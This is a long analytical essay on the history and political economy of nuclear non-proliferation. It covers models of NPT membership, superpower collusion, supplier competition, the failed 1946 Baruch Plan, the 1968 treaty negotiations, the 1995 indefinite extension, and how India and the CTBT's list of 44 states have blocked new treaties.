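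American diplomacy played a larger part in getting the former Soviet republics to join. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet warheads on their territory when they became independent, and they joined as non-nuclear-weapon states after American mediation and financial help. In 1994 Ukraine also received written assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia that they would respect its borders. Russia broke this assurance by invading in 2014 and 2022. Verdier assumes that the buyer's promises are credible. Ukraine's case shows that this assumption matters, because a state that has handed over its warheads has to rely on a promise of security for decades. Bell et al. (2023) argue that American promises on proliferation were credible over the long term partly because both parties in Washington supported the policy. If so, future buyers without such a consensus will have less credible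 guarantees and will have to offer more.

India, Pakistan and Israel are the states that neither the treaty nor a side deal brought in. In the model, they stayed out because the concessions needed to make them join were too great. For India, the concession was nuclear disarmament by the existing powers. Verdier argues that those powers could not have disarmed even if they had wanted India in, because a superpower that disarmed could no longer protect the allies whose membership depended on its protection.

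But the three countries don't all fit the model's pairs of rivals equally well. Israel's neighbours had no nuclear weapons, and Israel wanted the bomb mainly as insurance against defeat by conventional armies. India's nuclear-armed rival was China, which could join the treaty without giving up any warheads. Pakistan's decision depended on India's, whereas in the model a state's condition for joining is the same whatever its rival does. That is only because Verdier assumes a state loses as much when only its rival is armed as it gains when it alone is armed. Suppose a state in the example would gain 5 from arming alone but lose 8 if only its rival were armed. It would join without payment if its rival joined, but would demand a payment of 3 if its rival stayed out. Much of what Pakistan wanted could therefore have come only from India.

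### Testing the model on ratification dates

Verdier tested the argument on 157 countries, leaving out the five nuclear-weapon states. He used a Cox model, a statistical method, to estimate how various factors raised or lowered the chance that a country would ratify the NPT in a given year if it had not already done so.

A country in an enduring rivalry (at least six militarised disputes with the same state over twenty years) ratified at a rate 41 per cent lower than a similar country without one. A superpower's defence guarantee raised the rate by 71 per cent, while American aid had little effect. Richer and more populous countries ratified more slowly, which Verdier had expected because they could more easily afford nuclear weapons. A one-standard-deviation increase in income per head lowered the rate by 35 per cent, and an equivalent increase in population lowered it by 23 per cent. But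 wealth is an ambiguous measure, because rich countries may have had other reasons to delay. West Germany, Italy and Japan, which all took until the mid-1970s to ratify, had large civilian nuclear industries that they wanted to shield from intrusive inspection.

Latin America was an exception. Membership of the Rio Pact, which commits the United States to defend its Latin American members, lowered the ratification rate by 57 per cent. Neither rivalry nor guarantees had a statistically significant effect until Verdier controlled for the pact. The only explanation he could readily offer was the region's difficult relations with Washington. The region's own 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons may also have made the NPT seem less urgent. Whatever the reason, the evidence that guarantees persuaded states to join depends on setting aside a group of states that had guarantees and were slow to join.

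Because 151 of the 157 countries had ratified by the end of the data, the test of ratification dates provides a good deal of evidence about why some countries joined sooner than others, but very little about why a few never joined.

Verdier also found that the ratification rate halved between 1977 and 1991, when disputes among the exporting states had weakened the sanction on outsiders. In the early 1990s the exporters tightened their controls, and Argentina, Brazil, Chile, South Africa and Algeria joined over the following years. The stricter controls may have contributed, but the Cold War had also ended, South Africa was ending apartheid, and Argentina and Brazil had begun to inspect each other's nuclear sites. In the model's terms, d rose and z fell in the same few years, so we cannot tell from the timing which of them brought these states in.

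### Why the superpowers had to act together

Verdier treats the nuclear powers as a single buyer, and so does not address why the United States and the Soviet Union would cooperate during the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman (2015) centre their theory on that cooperation. Earlier accounts described the NPT either as a grand bargain, in which most states preferred general restraint to a world full of nuclear powers, or as a cartel that the strong imposed on the weak. Coe and Vaynman argue that it was both, and that neither the bargain nor the cartel could have worked alone.

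A few states wanted nuclear weapons whatever the others did, and the superpowers had to coerce them. Coercion takes a lot of resources, so the superpowers could manage it only because most states complied willingly. Those states could safely comply only if they expected the superpowers to stop the few from getting weapons.

Each superpower also needed the other's help. If Washington threatened to abandon an ally over its nuclear programme, Moscow could offer that ally an alliance instead, and Washington would lose the ally without stopping the programme. In the ten-state example, if one superpower fully compensates states for the harm done by the other's sanction, the effective sanction falls from 2 to zero, and the tailored payments needed for the same eight members rise from 6 to 15.

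Coe and Vaynman call this cooperation collusion because the superpowers arranged it in private, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on certain other states. They trace it to the superpowers' experience with allies that acquired the bomb. Each superpower had once seen advantages in letting selected clients have it, but France and China both became more difficult allies once they did. They support the argument with documents from the treaty's negotiation and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

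The reviewers in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017) mostly admired the theory, but several had objections. The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubted that unruly allies caused the two powers to collude. He thought the Soviet Union had worried about West Germany all along, and that the United States changed course when Soviet missiles could reach American cities and it had to stabilise Europe. Elisabeth Roehrlich, another historian, asked how earlier cooperation fitted the theory, since the two powers had helped to create the IAEA in 1957 and had agreed a partial test ban in 1963. Both objections concern why the collusion began. Even if either is right, it could still be true that coercion was feasible only because few states needed to be coerced.

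Nuti's other, more serious criticism is that both superpowers enforced the rules selectively and treated the same country differently at different times. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union resented India's attacks on the NPT because they might encourage West Germany to refuse as well. By the time India tested a device in 1974, West Germany had signed, and the Soviet Union did not criticise the test. The United States objected to Pakistan's programme until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and Washington needed Pakistan's help. According to Verdier, it then maintained full military aid to Pakistan until 1990. The sanction d for staying out therefore shrank whenever a superpower found the outsider useful, as was often the case with the states that stayed out longest.

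Julia Macdonald asked whether one superpower could bear the burden alone, and whether China would cooperate as the Soviet Union had. The theory describes two superpowers and does not answer either question. Her questions have since become more pressing. In January 2026, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, from the Quincy Institute, a Washington research group that favours military restraint, described Russia and China as obstructing sanctions on Iran and North Korea that they had once supported. Russia had come to depend on Iran and North Korea for weapons to use in Ukraine. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the effects should spread beyond those two countries, because willing members joined expecting somebody to restrain the unwilling ones.

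### When sellers compete

A state that has decided to build a bomb still needs the means, and in the 1950s several governments were eager to sell them. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) argues that competition among these suppliers largely determined how far nuclear weapons spread. In the model, competition lowers c by making equipment cheaper and better. It also lowers d, because a buyer refused by one seller can go to another. If c falls from 3 to 2 in the ten-state example and nothing else changes, the tailored payments rise from 6 to 10.

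India used this competition skilfully. Its nuclear chief, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow in 1955 while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay, and Indian officials then told the Americans what the Soviet Union could provide. Indian officials also told the British about their talks with France, and Britain supplied a better reactor design than the French one. Canada sold India a larger reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water to run it. India refused international safeguards and made looser arrangements with each seller. It needed the Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology to produce the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

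American officials saw the danger, but each superpower feared that if it did not sell India the technology, the other would, and with less care about what India did next. Refusing would have reduced their influence without denying India the technology.

After India's test, the superpowers helped organise the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restricted sales of the most sensitive plants, which enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Gheorghe counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, a period in which South Africa also gave up its weapons. That is roughly one new nuclear-armed state every four years, then one every eight years, then one in 24 years.

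The counts fit the theory, but ten cases are too few to support it firmly. The seven early states include the United States, which built its bomb before there was a market. The NPT took effect in 1970, close to the break between the first two periods, so the treaty could also explain the slowdown.

Gheorghe describes the suppliers' group as highly effective from 1975 onwards, but Verdier points out that it did not meet for thirteen years and calls this a period of failure, in which Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea began to cheat. They may disagree because Gheorghe's statistics cover sales of complete facilities, which did fall sharply, but leave out trade in components. Pakistan acquired much of its enrichment technology piece by piece, with the help of smugglers. An agreement among suppliers can stop the sale of a whole plant more easily than the sale of its parts.

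### Did membership change what states did?

Almost every member of the NPT has kept its promise not to build nuclear weapons. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned against taking such a record as proof that a treaty works. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States prefer treaties that require only what they would do anyway, so high compliance may only mean that a treaty is shallow. Deeper treaties give members more reason to cheat and therefore need stronger enforcement.

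In the ten-state example, all eight members comply and both outsiders arm, but the treaty, with its sanction and side payments, changed the decisions of only five members. The other three, with z of 3 or less, had nothing to gain from arming, so a simple comparison of members with outsiders would wrongly credit the treaty with their compliance. The sanction on outsiders changed the decisions of the states at 4 and 5, and the sanction and side payments together changed those of the states at 6, 7 and 8. Without the sanction or the payments, the treaty text would have changed no decisions.

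That last figure understates what treaties in general can do, because it leaves out reassurance. A treaty that makes West Germany's restraint more certain can change Sweden's decision even if nobody is paid or threatened.

*Durable institution under fire?* cites research that more than thirty states have explored building nuclear weapons, while only four outside the five recognised powers have them today. So the treaty covered states that might have built them. These numbers do not show how many stopped because of the treaty, since an alliance, a lack of money or a change of government could also have stopped them.

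Verdier describes two early statistical studies, by Singer and Tago and by Jo and Gartzke, which found that treaty members were less likely than non-members to develop nuclear weapons. Jo and Gartzke also tested whether states became less likely to seek weapons as total membership grew, and found no such relation. But states that do not want the bomb are the most willing to sign, so members would have a better record even if the treaty did nothing. This problem is hard to dismiss because Verdier found that much the same factors predict joining the treaty as predict giving up weapons, and he concluded that the two could be seen as a single decision.

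Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the two in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They used states' records of joining treaties to estimate how inclined each one was to accept such commitments, and adjusted for that inclination when comparing NPT members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, which suggests that the treaty had an effect of its own. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but it depends on how well a general willingness to sign treaties reflects a government's private interest in the bomb. India, for example, has joined a great many treaties but stayed out of the NPT and built nuclear weapons. And since nearly every state eventually joined the NPT, there are few non-members to compare with members.

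Jeffrey Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) combines statistical analysis with case histories and also concludes that the treaty and the institutions around it have restrained their members. The case histories can help show what a government was planning before it signed, which statistics alone cannot settle. They do not remove the selection problem, because governments seldom record what they would have done without the treaty.

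The problem is hardest to resolve for allies under a security guarantee. Taiwan was a member of the NPT when the United States stopped Taiwan's efforts to obtain plutonium, and its membership gave Washington a legal ground for objecting. But Taiwan also depended on the United States for its defence. If Taiwan had never signed, Washington would still have had that leverage and would probably have wanted to use it just as much.

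## Why the 1946 plan for international control failed and the 1968 treaty was concluded

The NPT, which South Korea and Taiwan joined, was the second attempt at a general agreement on nuclear weapons. In the first, in 1946, the United States offered to hand its atomic plants to an international authority and eventually give up its bombs, and the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide ban. Neither proposal became a treaty. In 1968 the same two governments completed the NPT, which set no date for either of them to give up any weapons.

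Each attempt had to settle who must agree, what each side would give up and when, who would inspect, and who could block punishment.

### An authority to own the uranium

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. Its members were the eleven states then on the Security Council, plus Canada. Only the United States had the bomb. The State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, to prepare the American position. The committee recruited a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. The board's leading scientist was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

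*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. The report argued that inspection alone would not be enough, because making fuel for a power station involves most of the same steps as making material for a bomb. Inspectors at a national plant would therefore have to guess what its owner intended. Under the proposed plan, if anyone other than the Authority ran such a plant, that alone would prove a violation.

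Governments could keep power stations and research reactors under licence. The Authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, treated so that it would not readily explode. Denaturing never worked as the consultants hoped, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI.

The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have plants too. The report named no penalties. A seizure would alert other governments, which would decide how to respond. Lilienthal accepted that this provided only a warning, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable.

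Under the plan, the United States would hand over its facilities and knowledge in stages. Acheson's covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) put raw materials first, then industrial plants, then explosives. He estimated that disclosing the information needed just to discuss the plan might shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by a year. The letter set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

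### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the Commission. Baruch presented his version on 14 June 1946, in the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and he added punishment for violations: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate in the Security Council.

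Baruch also specified that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the plan called for a survey of Soviet resources before the United States had given up anything comparable.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with the opposite sequence. He proposed a convention that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require all existing bombs to be destroyed within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. A committee would meanwhile study how to check compliance, and the veto would stay. Papers Past's *Soviet’s Proposal* records that the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, objected that thirty countries had signed a ban on gas and germ warfare in 1925, yet all the major states had continued to research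 those weapons.

The Commission could adopt a report by majority, and on 30 December it approved one based largely on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, the Soviet government said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

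The majority could not go further without Soviet agreement. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and no treaty could have bound the Soviet Union without its consent. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, follows the talks through two more reports, a Soviet veto in the summer of 1948 and a General Assembly resolution that autumn endorsing the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6. The Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

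### Was it the veto, the order of steps or Stalin?

Baruch's veto clause attracted the most attention. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called it "unrealistic", and Gromyko attacked it in his first reply. The clause also reversed American policy. Wu recounts that in the UN Charter negotiations a year earlier, the United States had wanted a veto because it would not let the Council order American forces into action without its consent.

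Yet dropping the clause that abolished the veto on punishment would probably have changed little. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary Henry Wallace all argued that the veto made little practical difference. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, other states could go to war with it without a Council vote, and if they were unwilling to fight, abolishing the veto would not change that. The Soviet Union also objected to much more than the terms on punishment. In July 1946 Gromyko said his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

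The critics did overlook that the clause could have let a majority run the agency that would own Soviet plants and decide where to build new ones. The Commission's first report, in an extract held by the National Library of New Zealand, states that the unanimity rule "shall have no relation to the work of the international control agency". The Soviet Union had good reason to fear majority control, since it had one of the twelve votes on the Commission and only Poland abstained with it in December. But this was really an objection to international ownership, which the consultants had proposed before Baruch raised the veto.

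The order of steps was a more serious obstacle, because each government wanted the other to take the first big risk. If the United States had abandoned Baruch's plan after the uranium survey, it would have kept its bombs and gained a map of Soviet deposits. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the plan required it to show both. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, and inspections might never have begun. Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until the rest of the world was unable to arm.

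In 1948 the Soviet Union offered to bring in the ban and the controls at the same time. This was a real change in its position, but it did not remove the risk to the United States, because a ban could take effect in a day while an international authority would need years to survey mines and take over plants.

Two sides that distrust each other can often trade concessions in small steps, so that neither risks much at once, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not easily do this. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, so it had little to give up gradually, and the Soviet Union could not take back information after revealing it. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned a great deal about Soviet military weaknesses. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have satisfied both governments.

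The remaining explanation is that Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. He began a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, examines cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. A few weeks later Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. Holloway cautions that this approval does not show Stalin wanted an agreement, or even thought one possible. Stalin also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its nuclear monopoly, and for that he needed an alternative that looked reasonable.

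Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The first claim suggests that no offer would have worked, but the second suggests that Stalin may have refused partly because he expected Truman to refuse. The existence of a Soviet bomb programme does not show which explanation is right, since the United States was also building bombs while it offered to give them up.

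Nobody tested Stalin's position with an offer of early American disarmament. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman's administration had lost hope by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda. They conclude that the failure had more than one sufficient cause. That seems right, since Stalin's determination to have a bomb and the American refusal to disarm first would each probably have been enough, though it is much harder to believe that the veto clause would have been.

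A different voting rule could not have saved the plan either. The ten states in the majority could have signed a treaty among themselves, but the United States would give up its bombs only if the Soviet Union could not build any. A treaty that disarms its strongest member therefore needs the consent of every state that could soon build a bomb.

### A narrower aim

By 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons each, and Britain, France and China had also tested devices. A secret 1963 study, described by Carl Robichaud in the magazine Asterisk, warned President Kennedy that eight more states, including Sweden, India, Japan and Germany, might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade. The two superpowers now had a common interest in stopping the spread, which is the starting point of Coe and Vaynman's theory of collusion. Neither proposed to give up its own weapons,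 so they did not have to settle who would disarm first.

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated mainly through the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, which they chaired jointly. Each produced a draft treaty in late summer 1965, and the drafts differed most over NATO. The United States had proposed a fleet of ships carrying nuclear missiles, jointly owned by several allies and with crews of mixed nationality. It saw the fleet as a way to give West Germany a share in nuclear defence without a bomb of its own, while the Soviet Union thought it looked like a way for West Germany to get a bomb.

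The American draft prohibited transfers that would give another state or organisation an independent power to use nuclear weapons, so it would have allowed the joint fleet as long as the United States could veto a launch. The Soviet draft prohibited any transfer of ownership or control, including through a group of states, which would have ruled out the fleet even with an American veto.

The dispute became easier to settle as American and European support for the fleet faded. In late 1966 the two governments agreed on wording that barred the transfer of nuclear weapons, or of control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". This ruled out joint ownership, and the Soviet Union got a treaty under which West Germany could not own a bomb or a share of one. The wording did not mention American weapons that stayed under American control on allied territory. The United States told its allies that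 these could remain, and it kept its weapons in West Germany.

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical texts that left the article on inspection blank. Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy agency, already inspected the Community's five non-nuclear members, which did not want IAEA inspectors to replace Euratom's. The Soviet Union objected that the Europeans would be inspecting themselves. In January 1968 the two sides agreed on an article that let states conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", which gave Euratom a role. Britain and the United States also volunteered to open their civilian plants to inspection, so that German and Italian companies would feel less disadvantaged.

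### What the other states obtained

The August 1967 text offered the non-nuclear states little. It mentioned disarmament only in the preamble and had no time limit. The other governments at Geneva spent the next seven months trying to improve it. Mexico pressed for an article on disarmament and a stronger one on peaceful nuclear energy, and its efforts shaped Articles VI and IV. Italy objected to a permanent commitment in a field that was changing quickly, and the drafters gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years. A Swedish proposal led to a provision letting a majority of the parties call further review conferences every five years.

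The non-nuclear states failed to get a timetable for disarmament. India, Sweden and others wanted the treaty tied to specific measures, such as an end to nuclear tests and to the production of bomb material. The superpowers argued that linking the treaty to further agreements would only delay it. Article VI therefore mentions none of these measures.

The non-nuclear states also failed to get a binding guarantee against nuclear attack. Instead, on 19 June 1968, the Security Council adopted Resolution 255, which welcomed the stated intention of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union to help any non-nuclear party to the treaty that suffered or faced nuclear aggression. The three powers would act through the Council, where a permanent member could veto the help even if it was the attacker. India and Pakistan, both on the Council at the time, abstained.

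The superpowers conceded mostly on points that placed little immediate burden on them. A disarmament timetable would have limited their arsenals, and a guarantee could have drawn them into a war. The 25-year term was a more substantial concession than it looked, because it gave the other states a date on which they could reopen the bargain.

### A treaty that could begin without everyone

The Geneva committee worked by consensus and never endorsed the final text. In March 1968 it sent the superpowers' joint draft to the General Assembly with its report. The Assembly decides by vote, so no single government could block the text there. The sponsors still needed broad support, and in late May they strengthened the promises on peaceful nuclear energy to win over doubtful governments.

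On 12 June 1968 the Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, and France, India, Argentina and Brazil were among those that abstained. The vote was not binding, and Pakistan, which voted in favour, has never signed the treaty. The Assembly had also endorsed the plan for international control by a large majority in 1948, but no treaty followed because the Soviet Union voted against it. In 1968 both the United States and the Soviet Union voted in favour.

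The treaty could enter into force only after Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and any 40 other signatories had ratified it. The first three were its depositaries (the governments that hold the official documents), and each could have stopped the treaty by refusing to ratify. No other government could, because another signatory could take the place of one that refused. After Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the US Senate put off its vote until March 1969. The treaty took effect on 5 March 1970, with 46 parties by Robichaud's count.

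| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Soviet proposal, 1946 | NPT, 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | In practice, both the United States and the Soviet Union | The same two | Three depositaries and any 40 other signatories |
| What each side gave up, and when | All states: dangerous plants, in stages. United States: its bombs, once controls worked | United States: its bombs, within three months. Controls to be worked out separately | Non-nuclear states: the right to acquire weapons, on joining. Nuclear-weapon states: the right to transfer them, on joining; disarmament talks with no deadline |
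| Who would inspect | The new Authority | At first unspecified; later, bodies under the Security Council | The IAEA, in non-nuclear-weapon states |
| Who could block punishment | Nobody | Any permanent member of the Security Council | Any permanent member, if the case reached the Council |

The NPT's approach to punishing violations is closer to Gromyko's proposal than to Baruch's. The United States, which had called ending the veto essential in 1946, accepted a treaty in 1968 that left the veto untouched. It could accept this because it was no longer giving up the weapons it could use to respond to a violation.

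The same fact helps to explain why the treaty could begin without France, China and India. France told the Assembly that it would not sign but would behave like the states that did. China denounced the treaty, and India objected that it restricted only the states without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union did not want French or Chinese arsenals outside the treaty, but those arsenals did not leave either of them defenceless. India's absence mainly hurt Pakistan.

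Other states could join later without renegotiating the treaty. West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries ratified it in 1975, after settling how Euratom and the IAEA would share inspections. Membership reached 91 that year. Egypt ratified in 1981. France and China joined in 1992 and kept their arsenals, since both had tested nuclear weapons before the treaty's cut-off date. Brazil joined in 1998 and Cuba in 2002.

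If the treaty had required ratification by all five nuclear-weapon states, and France and China had still waited until 1992, it would have taken effect 22 years later than it did. If it had also required India's ratification, it would still not be in force. Such a condition might have made these governments behave differently, but it would also have let each of them demand concessions in return for ratifying.

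### The vote that nobody held

The treaty's first 25 years ended in 1995. Under Article X, a majority of the parties had to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods"; the article did not list expiry as an option. The treaty had 178 parties when the conference met in New York that April, so 90 votes were enough.

The United States, Russia and most European governments wanted the treaty to be permanent. Indonesia and about a dozen other non-aligned states proposed a series of 25-year terms, which would have let later conferences judge the nuclear-weapon states' progress on disarmament. Egypt and other Arab states did not want to bind themselves permanently while Israel stayed outside it.

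Canada gathered more than a hundred co-sponsors for a resolution making the treaty permanent, so opponents could no longer expect to defeat it. They could still insist on a vote and make the division public. If seventy or so states had voted against, governments would have disputed the treaty's legitimacy for years. The supporters therefore had a reason to offer concessions in return for agreement, and the opponents had a reason to settle before the vote, because they would get nothing if they lost.

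The conference's president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, negotiated a package in a small group of delegations, drawing on proposals from South Africa. It had four parts, which the conference adopted without a vote on 11 May:

- a decision that the treaty would continue in force indefinitely;
- a decision to hold a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings in most of the years between;
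- a set of principles and objectives, including a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, early talks on ending production of bomb material, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals;
- a resolution on the Middle East.

Arab states acquiesced in return for the Middle East resolution. The United States would not accept an earlier Arab draft that named Israel, so the final text, sponsored by the three depositaries, named no country. It called on all states in the region that had not yet joined the NPT to do so and to place their nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. It also urged practical steps towards a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Oman, Djibouti and the United Arab Emirates were also outside the treaty at the time, so the wording did not single out Israel, although every delegation knew that Israel mattered most.

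Dhanapala avoided asking the objectors to support the extension. The decision stated that a majority supported indefinite extension and that the treaty would therefore continue. A government could accept this as a statement of fact, and several, including Malaysia and Syria, recorded their disagreement afterwards.

Under a consensus rule, one objector could have demanded concessions nearly as large as the treaty's whole value to the others. Because a majority already supported extension, the objectors together could demand only concessions worth the difference between an extension everyone tolerated and one that many openly opposed. Miettinen and Vanberg's model predicts this, because players who know that the others can proceed without them have less reason to hold out. The model does not fully explain the 1995 result, since the United States had lobbied intensively for months and many non-nuclear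 states wanted a permanent treaty for their own security.

The exchange was also uneven, because the treaty's extension was legally binding and permanent, while the promises on disarmament and the Middle East were political commitments with no penalty for failure. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013) argues that the non-nuclear states gave away their best chance to make the nuclear-weapon states disarm, when they could have threatened to abandon non-proliferation or renewed the treaty only for a limited period.

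A threat by non-nuclear states to abandon the treaty would have been hard to believe, because its collapse would have released their own neighbours from their promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, and might have hurt them more than the United States or Russia. A threat to extend the treaty only for a limited period was more credible, and such an extension would have preserved some of their leverage. But governments unsure whether the treaty would survive the next deadline would have had more reason to keep open the option of building nuclear weapons.

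The conference's second task was to agree on a declaration assessing how well the parties had kept the treaty over the previous five years. Delegates sought consensus, with no prospect of a majority vote. They failed, mainly because they could not agree on what to say about disarmament.

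## How single states have stopped new nuclear treaties

The Conference on Disarmament was responsible for carrying out two promises in the 1995 package: a nuclear test ban and talks on ending the production of bomb material. India blocked the test ban there in August 1996. The Conference has not concluded a treaty since then, and Pakistan has held up the talks on bomb material since 2009.

### India's objection and the route through New York

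The Conference began negotiating the test ban in January 1994 and had a nearly complete text by June 1996. India had first called for such a ban in 1954, but it objected to this one on two grounds.

The first was that the ban would restrict India more than the nuclear-weapon states. By 1996 there had been more than 2,000 nuclear tests, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), and India had carried out one of them. A ban would stop India's weapons development near its beginning, while the nuclear-weapon states could go on refining their designs with computer simulations and laboratory experiments that the treaty allowed. In January 1996 India proposed that the treaty should take effect only after all its parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. The five nuclear-weapon states would not accept a timetable.

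India's second objection was that the treaty could not enter into force without India's ratification. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said India would accept nothing that affected "our sovereign right to decide" whether to join. On 8 August she proposed that the treaty take effect once any 65 states had ratified it, and warned that India would block a text that still required its ratification. Her formula would have let India stay out without stopping the others, as it had done with the NPT. *Unfinished Business*, the history of the negotiations that Rebecca Johnson wrote for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, says India's decision to reject the treaty already appeared irrevocable. The offer may therefore have been tactical, but it concerned a separate decision, whether to block the treaty for other states as well.

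Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the negotiations, kept the condition, and India carried out its threat. It blocked the text in the negotiating committee, then joined Iran in blocking even a procedural report that left the text out. The Conference had never before failed to adopt a treaty it had negotiated.

Supporters now needed an official copy of the text that they could take elsewhere. On 22 August, just before the meeting closed, the Belgian ambassador suddenly asked the Conference, during a speech of thanks, to issue the draft treaty as one of its documents. The president recorded the decision before anyone objected. A few hours later, Australia asked the General Assembly in New York to take up the treaty. Australia's resolution had 127 co-sponsors, more than two-thirds of the UN's members, so India gave up its plan to propose amendments. On 10 September the Assembly adopted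 the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya voting against. SIPRI's *'Unfinished business' on the anniversary of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* records that 71 states, including all five nuclear-weapon states, signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature two weeks later.

### Why the treaty names 44 states

India blocked the treaty's text for less than a month before the General Assembly adopted it. But the adopted text included Article XIV, which allowed any one of 44 listed states to block the treaty's entry into force.

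Most negotiators had wanted a looser condition. Australia suggested requiring 60 ratifications by any states, and Japan suggested 30. Sweden proposed 40, including the five nuclear-weapon states. The United States also wanted all five, but suggested that if other states held up the treaty, those that had ratified could meet and waive the remaining conditions. Britain, Russia and China insisted that India, Israel and Pakistan ratify too, because they had nuclear programmes and had not joined the NPT. Egypt supported this stricter condition because it would bind Israel, and Pakistan supported it because it would bind India.

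The condition was therefore aimed at eight states. In March 1996 Britain suggested a formula that would have identified only those eight, but Japan and South Africa feared that it would legitimise three more nuclear powers. Arab governments objected to any recognition of Israel's arsenal, which Israel itself preferred not to acknowledge, and India complained of being singled out.

The negotiators then looked for a neutral criterion that would include the eight among many others. Ramaker's draft of 28 May listed 37 states that would host certain monitoring facilities, and India responded by withdrawing its stations from the network. His draft of 28 June instead listed the 44 members of the Conference that also appeared in IAEA lists of states with nuclear power or research reactors. The wording excluded Iraq because the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to gain leverage by threatening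 not to ratify. The negotiators thus knew how much power a listed state would have, yet they gave that power to 36 states besides the eight they wanted to include.

Those extra places still matter. UNODA's *History of the Treaty* lists nine of the 44 that have yet to ratify:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
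- Russia signed and ratified, but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Six of the nine are among the original eight. The other three, Egypt, Iran and North Korea, are on the list only because of the broader criterion. Any one of them could keep the treaty out of force even if all eight ratified.

Britain, Russia and China might have accepted less than they demanded. UNIDIR cites a former American official who recalled a Russian memo proposing that the five nuclear-weapon states conclude the treaty among themselves if the Geneva talks failed. If the memo existed, Russia could have accepted a treaty without India, Israel and Pakistan. China called the rules for inspections a make-or-break issue but never described the list of required states that way. In late June, after President Clinton had spoken to Prime Minister John Major, Britain's ambassador, Michael Weston, received instructions to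 be more flexible, but they came too late to have any effect. Ramaker could not tell a real minimum from a bargaining position. With a deadline approaching, he feared that rejection by any of the five would send the talks back to the beginning.

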